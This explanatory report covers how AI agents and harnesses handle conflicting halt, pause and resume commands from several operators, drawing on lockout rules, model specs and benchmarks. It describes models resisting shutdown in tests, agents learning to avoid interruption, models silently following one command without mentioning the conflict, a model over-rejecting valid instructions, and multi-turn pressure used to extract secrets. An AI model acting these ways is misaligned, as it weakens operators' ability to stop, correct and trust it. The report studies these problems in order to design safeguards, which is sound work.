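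OSHA allows an employer to have an absent owner's lock removed, but the employer must first verify that the owner isn't on the premises and make all reasonable efforts to reach them. The employer must also ensure that the owner knows about the removal before the owner resumes work there. Otherwise Ben might arrive the next morning and reach under a robot that he still believes is on hold.

Dev can follow these steps at 15:10, then inspect the aisle and record what he found. If a mistaken restart could seriously injure someone, a second person should confirm the release. In the database migration, the team lead's deputy could release an abandoned hold after checking that the balances are right and the midnight deletion is still cancelled.

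Preventing abandoned holds is better than having to resolve them. OSHA requires an orderly transfer of lockout protection between shifts, and an arbiter could similarly prompt Ben to release his hold or hand it to Dev before he signs off. If he hands it over, the arbiter should add Dev's hold before removing Ben's so that the set of holds is never empty.

### Resuming after a pause

An agent should restart differently after a halt than after a pause. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* describes robot arms whose controller triggers a protective stop when the arm gets close to a limit. After a protective stop, the program continues from where it stopped, but after an emergency stop it restarts from the beginning.

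Restarting from the beginning can be unsafe. If the migration agent started again from the first customer, it would read the zero it had left in the old database and write that over the €40 in the new one. So after a halt, the agent should wait for a new order that accounts for the work it has already done.

The usual mistake with pauses is letting a resume command cancel too many of them. Browser Use's *Resume Task* describes an interface for an AI agent that operates a web browser. A user can resume a paused task but not a stopped one, and the resume command names the task but not the pause it is meant to end. Suppose the engineer pauses the migration to inspect a damaged record, and the team lead pauses it to wait for a backup. When the backup finishes and the team lead sends "resume", an arbiter given only the task would restart the agent while the engineer is still editing the record.

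Each pause therefore needs its own identifier, and a resume command should cancel only the pause it names. The set of holds now has one entry per command instead of one per operator. If the team lead pauses the migration once for the backup and again for a meeting, ending the first pause leaves the second in force. A resume command has no effect on anyone's halt.

Some software already links each resumption to a particular interruption. In Open-RMF, an interruption of a robot's task is an object in the program, and the resume command belongs to that object (ROS, *Class RobotUpdateHandle::Interruption*). The task also resumes if the program destroys the object, so a bug that discards it too early could set the robot moving. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists pausing and deferring until a condition is met as separate ways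 to interrupt an agent. An arbiter could treat the team lead's wait for the backup as a deferral, which would end when the backup finished and leave the engineer's pause in force.

The situation may change while an agent is paused. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, when a person approves a suspended action, the system records the approval and evaluates the action again instead of running it directly. In the migration, a customer might spend €15 during the pause, so an agent that had already read the balance as €40 should read it again before writing anything.

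### What to tell the operators

An operator whose command loses needs to know that it lost. Otherwise Chi may think the robot is broken and keep sending "continue", or send a second robot into the same aisle. After each conflict, the arbiter should tell every operator involved:

- which command took effect, and who gave it;
- which commands did not, and whether the arbiter has discarded them;
- whose holds are still in force, and why, if they gave a reason;
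- who can release each hold, and who can do so if its owner is away.

At 14:00:03, Chi's screen might show that the robot has stopped for Ana and Ben, that it has discarded Chi's "continue", and that Dev can release a hold if its owner has left. Ana's notice can be shorter, because she just needs to know that the robot will not move again while her hold is in force.

The arbiter should never require a reason for a hold, because Ana can't type one while she is trapped. It should require a reason from anyone who releases somebody else's hold.

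People who never gave a command may also need notice of a restart. Before a machine restarts after lockout, OSHA requires employers to make sure everyone is clear of the machine and to tell affected employees that the locks are off. These include people who work nearby and never applied a lock. In the migration, the people to notify would include the support staff who use the customer records.

The arbiter also needs a log that operators can check later. A US lockout rule reprinted by FindLaw requires a coordinator to keep a continuous log of who applied and removed each lock, and on what dates. A robot may stop several times an hour, so the arbiter's log needs exact times as well as dates.

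### When a stopped AI system may resume

None of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The EU's AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't specify how the system may leave that state.

Proposed laws have gone only a little further. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Under California's PAUSE Act, which failed to become law, a human moderator would have decided when a companion chatbot could resume. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until the moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the company running the chatbot, and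 so could have faced the same commercial pressure that worried OSHA's committee.

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. There was no statutory procedure for restarting them. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide release on 1 July. Perez considers this the kind of structured reopening that current rules neglect. But the government never published its order, so outsiders couldn't check what it required for a restart.

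Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop AI activity state their reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that those conditions are met. Each order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Expiry is easier to defend here than in the warehouse, because an authority with staff to track deadlines is less likely than Ben to forget a hold, and an indefinite order could keep a harmless system off for years. An order could still expire too early if the authority missed the deadline while the system remained dangerous. Requiring the named certifier's approval before a restart, even after the order expires, would reduce that risk but would leave some harmless systems stopped for longer.

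## How language-model agents handle conflicting instructions

Holds protect people only if something enforces them every time, which ordinary code can do on a robot. Many language-model agents have no separate arbiter, so the harness passes everyone's messages to the model, which must choose which to follow. That choice depends partly on the rules its developer trained it on and partly on unintended biases, such as a tendency to follow whichever instruction comes first.

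### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From the top, the levels are:

- *root*: fixed rules from OpenAI, which nobody can override in a conversation;
- *system*: other rules from OpenAI, which can vary between products;
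- *developer*: instructions from the company that builds an application on the model;
- *user*: instructions from whoever is using the application;
- *guideline*: defaults that the context alone can override.

Text that the model reads in a file, on a web page or in a tool's output has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

Between levels this is the rank rule, but OpenAI uses other rules when two instructions have the same level.

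| Conflict | What the model should do | Basic rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's instruction and a user's | Follow the developer's | Rank |
| Two user messages | Follow the later one | Recency |
| Two root principles | Default to inaction | Most conservative wins |

Inaction works well when two root principles conflict because most of them are prohibitions, and doing nothing usually satisfies both. It would work much less well for an agent between two database writes.

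In the migration, the engineer, the team lead and the head of operations would normally all write at user level. By default, the agent should then ignore their ranks in the company and follow the latest message. If the team lead orders a halt and, a second later, the head of operations orders the agent to continue, the agent should continue, even if the head of operations never saw the halt. The company can change this by writing a rule at developer level, such as "a halt from any of these three people stands until that person releases it". The model should then rank that rule above anything the three people type.

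OpenAI's wording is less clear about conflicting instructions within one message. In one place, the model should drop an instruction that conflicts with a later *instruction* of the same authority, but the fuller definition mentions only a later *message*. The difference matters whenever a harness combines several people's commands into one message.

The model may also disregard an instruction that appears mistaken. This could help Ana if the model infers that Chi doesn't know Ana is trapped. It could also work against Ben, whose halt command may appear mistaken if the model lacks information about what he can see.

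This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, along with a few unspecified small ones. None of the listed changes concerns the levels of authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company wants models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. A model that settled a dispute between two operators by asking which outcome was best for the world would be going beyond the chain of command.

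Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, applies a version of the most-conservative-wins rule. When two operator instructions conflict and one is more permissive, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. "Operator" here means a company that deploys Claude, so the rule would cover conflicts within that company's standing instructions rather than between two employees in a chat. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to stop it or shut it down, although Claude may object.

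It is sometimes unclear which instruction is more cautious. In the migration, undoing the changes takes more steps than halting but might do less harm. An agent that never resists a stop command still needs to know who may restart it.

### Following the higher-ranked user

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how models handle conflicting instructions. They test conflicting text, mostly in prompts that the model reads before it begins work, and none of them tests a halt command sent to an agent in the middle of an action. They therefore measure arbitration under fairly easy conditions, where the model can see all the commands and has no action in progress.

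*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the situation most similar to the migration. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, gives simulated employees authority scores from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In one example, the chief executive tells the agent to halt the development of new models and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue development and post updates on a personal blog. The model receives all the requests in one turn.

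Yang and colleagues scored two abilities. *Selection* measures whether the model accepts valid instructions and rejects invalid ones, with a penalty for either error. *Execution* measures whether its answer meets the requirements of the valid instructions, such as a 100-word limit. The table gives scores out of 100 for 7 of the 26 models.

| Model | Selection | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
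| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |

The best models choose well between conflicting instructions, but newer models aren't reliably better. The selection score for OpenAI's models fell from 94.5 with GPT-5.1 to 57.1 with GPT-5.2, then rose to 96.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that upgrades its agent's model could therefore make the agent worse at resolving conflicting instructions.

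GPT-5.2's main fault was rejecting too many instructions. It accepted only 46 per cent of those it should have accepted, and found exactly the right set in 11 per cent of cases. In the migration, an agent with this fault that was told to "stop copying" might also drop a colleague's compatible request to keep the backup running.

A model with a high selection score can still fail the highest-ranked user. Across 368 scenarios with a conflict, Gemini 3 Pro failed to meet a requirement from that user in 40 (11 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 121 (33 per cent). When Yang and colleagues gave models that user's request on its own, execution improved by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models would apparently have made some of these mistakes for a single user too.

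Stating the ranks explicitly did not reliably help either. One version of the prompt included a register of authenticated identities and ranks and a procedure for settling conflicts. Execution rose by about 7 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed no clear change for the other two models tested. In another version, the most junior job title carried the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task rather than title. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. Such a model might underrate the authority of Ana, a floor worker, even if the company had given her the final say on halts.

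Muses-Bench also assumes that when requests conflict, the higher-ranked user's is correct. That would be the wrong rule for halt commands in the warehouse. On the benchmark, an agent that stopped because an intern had noticed a danger could lose points for disobeying the chief executive. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the rank rule. Yang and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and warn that relying on seniority alone can reinforce imbalances of power.

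### When there are up to twelve ranks

Some organisations need more priority levels than a chat format provides. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tagged each instruction with a number and told models to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks. About half require a short program that follows style rules, such as indentation width, with up to 12 priority levels. The others come from the prompts of 46 real agents and have up to seven levels.

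The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 per cent. All three date from early 2026, so these figures probably understate what the latest models can do.

The scores also understate how often models follow individual rules, because a model fails a task if it gets any part wrong. A typical programming task has six winning style rules, and the program must also work. A model that got each rule right 92 per cent of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in only 61 per cent of tasks (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61), which is roughly what GPT-5.4 scored on the programming tasks when it reasoned at length. Getting about one rule in twelve wrong is still too many errors for instructions such as "do not delete the old records".

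Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of levels while keeping the number of winning rules the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, when they went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts. The number of levels, conflicts and instructions all rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the drop. But the model should have ignored all the extra instructions, so adding overridden commands made it worse at carrying out the winning ones.

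More reasoning helps a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 per cent of the programming tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9 per cent with it set to high. The extra few seconds may be acceptable for a migration agent before an important write, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can't wait that long.

The specific numbers used as ranks also affect the result, although they shouldn't. In another version, where the larger number took priority, Zhang and colleagues shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order, so every conflict had the same correct answer as before. GPT-5.4's result still switched between pass and fail in about one task in six, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. An arbiter that compares two numbers in code gives the same answer whether the ranks are 55 and 61 or 54 and 63.

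Zhang and colleagues told models to follow the later of two instructions with the same number, as OpenAI does for messages at the same level. Their benchmark doesn't test this, because its conflicting instructions always have different numbers.

### Order and message boundaries

Laddha and colleagues measured what determines which command a model follows when nobody has stated a priority. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios in which up to five instructions ask for different versions of the same thing, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. They kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared, then scored 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models. They ran most of the models both with and without reasoning.

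Which instruction the agent followed depended heavily on whether the two instructions were in the same message. The first two columns cover conflicts between a user's instruction and a saved note, and the last covers conflicts between a policy given at the start of the conversation and a later instruction. The percentages exclude replies that followed neither instruction.

| Model family | First line wins, same message | First line wins, separate messages | Opening policy beats a later line |
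|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

Suppose Ben orders a halt and Chi orders the agent to continue. If the harness puts both commands in one message with Ben's first, all of these models will usually halt. If it sends them as two messages in the same order, the Qwen 3 models will usually continue. A programmer who merges messages to save money would replace something like the recency rule with its opposite. If the merged message listed senders alphabetically, the models would usually obey Ana over Ben and Chi.

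The last column shows that the Qwen models usually follow a later line over a conflicting rule that comes first and carries the most authority. A company therefore can't rely on a system-prompt rule to protect halts, at least on those models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models follow the higher-authority rule more often, which fits their training to rank system and developer messages above users' messages.

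In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models, even gpt-oss, followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest this may be because the chat formats put tool descriptions in the same place as the official policy, surrounding the policy with more text. When the policy was placed last instead, gpt-oss followed it more often, in about 88 per cent of conflicts. Qwen 3 also followed it more often, but rarely in a majority of conflicts. Placing a policy last also carries a risk, because a model that favours late text will favour an attacker's late text too.

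When the prompt stated priorities explicitly, reasoning made most Qwen models better at following them. Qwen3.5-27B followed the stated priority in 98.5 per cent of the replies that picked one of the instructions, but in 87 per cent of all replies, because it sometimes picked neither. A robot that ignored both "halt" and "continue" might keep moving.

How a model resolves conflicts between two operators doesn't determine how it resolves conflicts among three. Suppose a model behaves as if it ranked the operators Ana, Ben, Chi half the time and Chi, Ben, Ana the other half. Each operator wins half of their conflicts with any one other operator. When all three give conflicting commands, Ana and Chi each win half the time and Ben never wins, because someone always ranks above him. Another model could have the same results for every pair and choose Ben a third of the time. Laddha and colleagues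 found that forecasts based on pairs became more accurate for every model once they accounted for where the task appeared in the prompt. Even then, how a model treats Ben's "halt" against Chi's "continue" is a weak guide to what it will do when Ana also gives a command.

These experiments used short, invented instructions about harmless matters such as file locations, and included no closed commercial models. A model may give more weight to "halt" than to a preference about capital letters. Still, message boundaries often determine which instruction these models follow, and nobody designing an interrupt would choose that rule.

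### Several people over several turns

A conflict between operators can also last for a whole conversation. In one Muses-Bench test, the agent guards information that only some users may see. Over ten rounds, unauthorised users may falsely claim permission, apply pressure or role-play. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the last. Someone trying to end a halt without permission could repeat requests in the same way, though a model might maintain a halt more or less firmly than it protects confidential information.

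GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for keeping secrets but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, compared with 84.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The same trade-off applies to restarts, because an agent that is hard to talk out of a hold may also refuse the person entitled to release it, and so stay stopped longer than necessary.

The presence of other users can make a model better or worse at protecting private information. Yang and colleagues compared conversations in which an attacker was alone with the agent to ones in which legitimate users also spoke. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score dropped by about 20 points over the conversation when others were present, compared with 7 when the attacker was alone. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when others were present, but its score dropped by 28 points when the attacker was alone. A test with a single user can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it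 will be in a team.

Keeping track of several speakers is hard even when none of them is hostile. In a third test, the agent had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. Four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for everyone than when each participant spoke separately, even though the participants' availability was the same. When everyone's availability was known from the start, having one organiser raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63 to 94 per cent.

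This suggests having the harness show the model one current list, such as "Holds in force: Ben", instead of a long chat in which Ana, Ben and Chi have all issued and withdrawn commands. The model would then have less to reconstruct, though this works only if ordinary software keeps the list.

### Conflicts that models don't mention

When two commands conflict, models rarely tell the operator that they followed only one. In WhoWins, at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned or hinted at the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed phrases, so they may have missed replies that were worded unusually.

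Models often detect the conflict without reporting it. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five models two opposed roles of equal authority, such as a risk-seeking adviser and a risk-averse one. They either asked directly whether the roles were compatible or set an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

| What the model wrote | Direct question | Ordinary task |
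|---|---|---|
| The two roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing about a conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models took one side in 45 per cent of replies, compromised in 30 per cent, answered separately for each role in 23 per cent and refused in 2 per cent. Of the compromises, 35 per cent leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62 per cent of the compromises favoured the buyer. An operator who reads that an agent has "balanced" two requests could easily believe that it treated both equally.

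The five models were small or medium-sized, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and larger models might point out conflicts more often. Another language model judged the replies. A conflict of roles is also easier to overlook than a conflict of commands, because a person can be partly cautious and partly bold, but the migration agent can't partly stop.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in larger models with plainer contradictions. The researchers added conflicts, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten sentences", to 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and other texts. When asked whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both overlooked conflicts and false alarms. When asked to carry out the request, it alerted the user in 45 per cent of cases: in 36 per cent it asked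 for clarification, and in 9 per cent it explained how it had resolved the conflict and went ahead. GPT-4o, an older model, answered without warning in 97.5 per cent of cases with one or two conflicts.

The simplest remedy is for the harness to ask the model, as a separate question, whether any of several people's commands conflict before the agent acts on them. The 96 per cent that Lee and colleagues found is encouraging, but it doesn't measure false alarms because every pair of roles they used conflicted. The lower figure from He and colleagues is a better guide because they included requests with no conflict.

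Some conflicts are also harder to spot than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 per cent when both requirements concerned the same thing, such as length, but 74.6 per cent when they concerned different things, such as a required phrase and the overall style. A conflict between "halt" and "continue" should be easy to spot, but one between "halt" and "make sure the invoices go out at six" will be harder, since the model has to realise that the invoices depend on the migration.

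An agent can acceptably stay silent about a conflict when one person changes their mind, because announcing every such conflict would be tiresome. Silence is much more dangerous when the conflict is between operators, because someone whose halt command the agent ignored may walk up to the machine believing it has stopped.

### Interrupts during the work

Two studies described earlier interfered with agents at work, but neither combined an interrupt with a disagreement between operators. Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupted web tasks that each had only one user, and in the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, no second operator told the models to continue.

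Conflicting commands that arrive while an agent is working also create a timing problem. Suppose the migration agent calls a tool that copies 50 records a second for 90 seconds. The team lead orders a halt at 10 seconds, and the head of operations orders the agent to continue at 60 seconds. In a simple harness, the model reads neither order until the tool has finished.

| Time | What happens | Records copied since the halt |
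|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The copying tool starts | – |
| 10 s | The team lead orders a halt | 0 |
| 60 s | The head of operations orders the agent to continue | 2,500 |
| 90 s | The tool finishes and the model reads both commands | 4,000 |

The agent has copied 4,000 records against the team lead's wishes before the model can choose between the commands. The model also receives both commands together, although they were sent 50 seconds apart. If the harness puts them in one message, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested will probably follow the halt because it comes first. If it sends them separately, many will follow the order to continue. A model following OpenAI's written rule for separate messages should also continue, unless a developer-level instruction gives halts priority.

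Better training could make the model's choice at 90 seconds more reliable, but it would not remove the 80-second delay before it. To act on the halt at 10 seconds, the harness itself has to stop the tool, which it can do without any input from the model.

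## Enforcing the choice outside the model

There are six steps between the arrival of a halt command and the notice that tells everyone what happened, and either the model or the harness can carry out each one. The table shows these steps for the team lead's halt, sent 10 seconds into a 90-second copying job.

| Step | The model is the arbiter | The harness is the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the message | The model reads it when the tool finishes, at 90 seconds | The harness reads it on arrival |
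| Check the sender | The model goes by the name and tone of the message | The harness looks up the account's permanent ID in a list of operators |
| Apply the rule | The model weighs the halt against the later order to continue | The harness adds the team lead to the set of holds |
| Block tool calls | The model has to refrain from making any | The harness refuses every call except those that lead to the safe state |
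| Settle work in progress | The model decides what counts as finished | The harness lets the tool finish the current record, then cancels the midnight deletion |
| Tell the operators | The model may not mention the conflict | The harness sends everyone involved a standard notice |

If the harness takes a tenth of a second to do this, the agent copies about 5 more records after the halt instead of 4,000. At 60 seconds, the head of operations orders the agent to continue. The harness finds a hold in force, discards the order and notifies the sender.

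This speed depends on the tool. If the copying job is a single uninterruptible database command, the harness has to wait for it just as the model does. The tool should therefore check for a hold after each record, or the designer should split the 90-second call into ninety one-second calls.

The harness can also enforce the choice without the model's cooperation, which matters because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that work "outside the agent's reasoning loop". The agent must not be able to tamper with them. A list of holds in a file that the agent can edit would not meet this requirement, even if ordinary code reads the file.

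Bengio and colleagues also recommend graduated responses, from slowing an agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down. If the team lead only suspects a fault, the harness could cut the copying rate from 50 records a second to 5 while someone checks. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. They base this advice on industry practice and existing governance frameworks, not on trials comparing designs.

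### What Harness-MU gains

One test of this approach comes from Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*. They put software around four language models and ran them on parts of Muses-Bench, the multi-user benchmark described earlier. Their system has four modules:

1. The *Gatekeeper*, which is ordinary code, records each user's rank and which secrets that user may see.
2. The *Mediator*, a language model, plans how to treat each user's request.
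3. *Workers*, one for each user, write the replies. No worker sees another user's conversation, so an attacker can't plant instructions in somebody else's.
4. The *ComplianceChecker*, also ordinary code, inspects each reply. It replaces any reply that leaks a secret and sends back any that breaks a stated requirement.

The table gives scores out of 100 without and with Harness-MU. The last column measures how well the model met the highest-ranked user's requirements when requests conflicted.

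| Model | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Following the top-ranked user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The largest gain in following instructions was 48.9 points, for GPT-4.1 nano on requests that didn't conflict. Weaker models benefited most.

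The gain in privacy comes from the final check. Before that check ran, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2 for keeping secrets, barely above the 92.6 it scored without Harness-MU. Giving each user a separate worker made the agent more helpful, but the model still leaked secrets until ordinary code blocked them.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the check and the benchmark use the same test. Both search the reply for the exact text of a secret, ignoring case, so neither would catch a model that described a password without writing it out. For instruction following, too, the software runs the benchmark's own tests on each draft and reports any failed requirements to the model.

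A halt is easier to enforce than secrecy in one respect. A model can reveal a secret in countless wordings, but it can change the database only through tool calls, which the harness can refuse. But refusing calls can't make a model do a task well. With Harness-MU, every model kept every secret, but GPT-4.1 nano still missed more than a fifth of the top-ranked user's requirements. A harness can guarantee that the migration agent writes nothing more, but if the engineer orders the agent to undo its changes, the harness can't guarantee that it undoes them correctly.

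Fan and colleagues tested text requirements and secrets, not interrupts. Their system can write each user a different reply, but the migration either continues or stops for everyone. Their system also made many more model calls than the usual arrangement, although it finished 11 per cent sooner in the DeepSeek privacy test because its workers ran in parallel.

### What interruptions teach a learning agent

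Even if a harness enforces every halt, an agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid being halted. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate their *interruption operator*, which turns any policy π (a rule for choosing actions) into one that people can interrupt:

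INT(π) = π_int with probability I × θₜ, and π otherwise.

Here π_int is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still. The variable I is 1 if someone is pressing the stop button and 0 otherwise, and θₜ is the probability that the agent responds to the button at step t. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, it learns the policy that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again.

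Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two common methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both keep an estimate Q(x, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation x. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(y, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(y, a′)

The reward just received is r, the new situation is y, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning takes the maximum over every possible next action a′, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have forced.

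Suppose a robot can enter an aisle or take a detour worth 8 points. In the aisle, driving on is worth 10 points and standing still is worth 2. Workers halt the robot on half of its trips through the aisle. With no immediate reward for entering and γ equal to 1, Q-learning values entering the aisle at 10, the value of driving on. Sarsa values it at 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the robot takes the detour to avoid being halted. A modified Sarsa that uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption doesn't have this problem.

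Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions only under certain conditions. One is that the software must record what the robot actually did. If it records "drive on" when a halt made the robot stand still, the robot will learn that driving on often achieves nothing.

The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions would prevent. The theory therefore lets the agent ignore some interruptions during training, and fewer as training continues. One formula El Mhamdi and colleagues give for the probability of obeying an interruption at step t is θₜ = 1 − c / log(t), where c is at most 1. With c at 1 and natural logarithms, an agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. That is tolerable in a simulator but not when the agent works beside Ana. The formula covers the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every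 agent at every step, and a smaller c or a faster schedule may work in practice.

### A strict operator and a lenient one

The following two-operator case is an inference from these results, not an experiment. Suppose Ben supervises the north aisle, Dev supervises the south aisle, and a halted trip earns nothing.

| Aisle | Operator | Trips halted | Reward for a completed trip | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
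| North | Ben | 40% | 10 | 6.0 |
| South | Dev | 10% | 9 | 8.1 |

An agent that learns from the averages prefers Dev's aisle, even though the north aisle is better when nobody interrupts. It might also learn to wait for a change of shift. If Dev is about to take over the north aisle and waiting carries a 1-point penalty, the agent averages 8 points by waiting (0.9 × 10 − 1) and 6 by going now.

The agent obeys every halt, so no rule for choosing between commands would prevent this. The warehouse's records would look better, because the share of trips halted would fall from 40 to 10 per cent. But if Ben halts the robot more often because he notices more hazards, the robot has moved its work to where people overlook them.

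With Q-learning and accurate records, the agent would compare 10 with 9 and choose the north aisle. But Ben may be halting the robot because the floor is slippery, and a robot that ignores halts won't learn from them that it should slow down there. The designer should therefore penalise the slip, once someone has confirmed it, and not the halt.

### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but doesn't dare to when the car behind is too close. Bob, in the second car, never interrupts. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Bob's car learns to follow closely because that keeps Adam from braking. Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow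 on the road, although his controls still work.

Using a safely interruptible method in each car separately doesn't solve this. Q-learning's estimates remain independent of the interruptions if each agent can observe every agent's actions, but an agent that observes only its own can't tell whether a poor result came from its own choice or from the interruption of another agent. The paper proposes signalling every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and having them all discard the data from that step.

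Discarding data is safe only if the interruption didn't depend on how the action turned out. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that removing every step that leads to a particular situation would make an agent believe it could never reach that situation. Human operators could easily cause this error. Suppose a robot's load slips on one fast turn in ten, and Ben halts the robot each time it does. If the software discards every halted turn, the remaining records contain no slips, and fast turns look safe.

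The proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a finite table, not the neural networks behind language models. The incentive could still arise if a developer trained a language-model agent on long tasks and scored every halted attempt as a failure, because the agent would score higher by avoiding whatever made people halt it.

### Six places to apply a halt

A harness controls only part of a deployed agent. Perez lists six places where someone can apply a halt, none of which stops everything.

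| Place | What a halt there does | Main limitation | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | Cuts off a tool | The program may retry or use another tool | Company deploying the agent |
| The program's server | Shuts down the program | Someone or something can start it elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
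| The model's servers | Stop answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Export controls cover buying processors, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Turns off the equipment | Logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts would cancel the midnight deletion if the agent has already placed it in the database's own scheduler.

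When operators control different parts of a system, one of them can stop the agent alone only if that operator can close every route the agent could use. If every change to the database passes through a single connection, whoever controls that connection can block all changes. If the agent can also use an administrator's console that another department runs, blocking the connection leaves the console open. Designers should therefore give an agent as few routes as possible.

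Even two halts can conflict. Suppose the team lead orders a halt, and an IT administrator revokes the agent's password just as the agent starts the second write needed to complete a customer's record. The revocation prevents the agent from finishing the record or cancelling a scheduled deletion. The operators need to agree beforehand to block new work, settle the current record, cancel scheduled jobs, and then revoke access, in that order. If the earlier steps take too long, the administrator should revoke access anyway and repair the record by hand.

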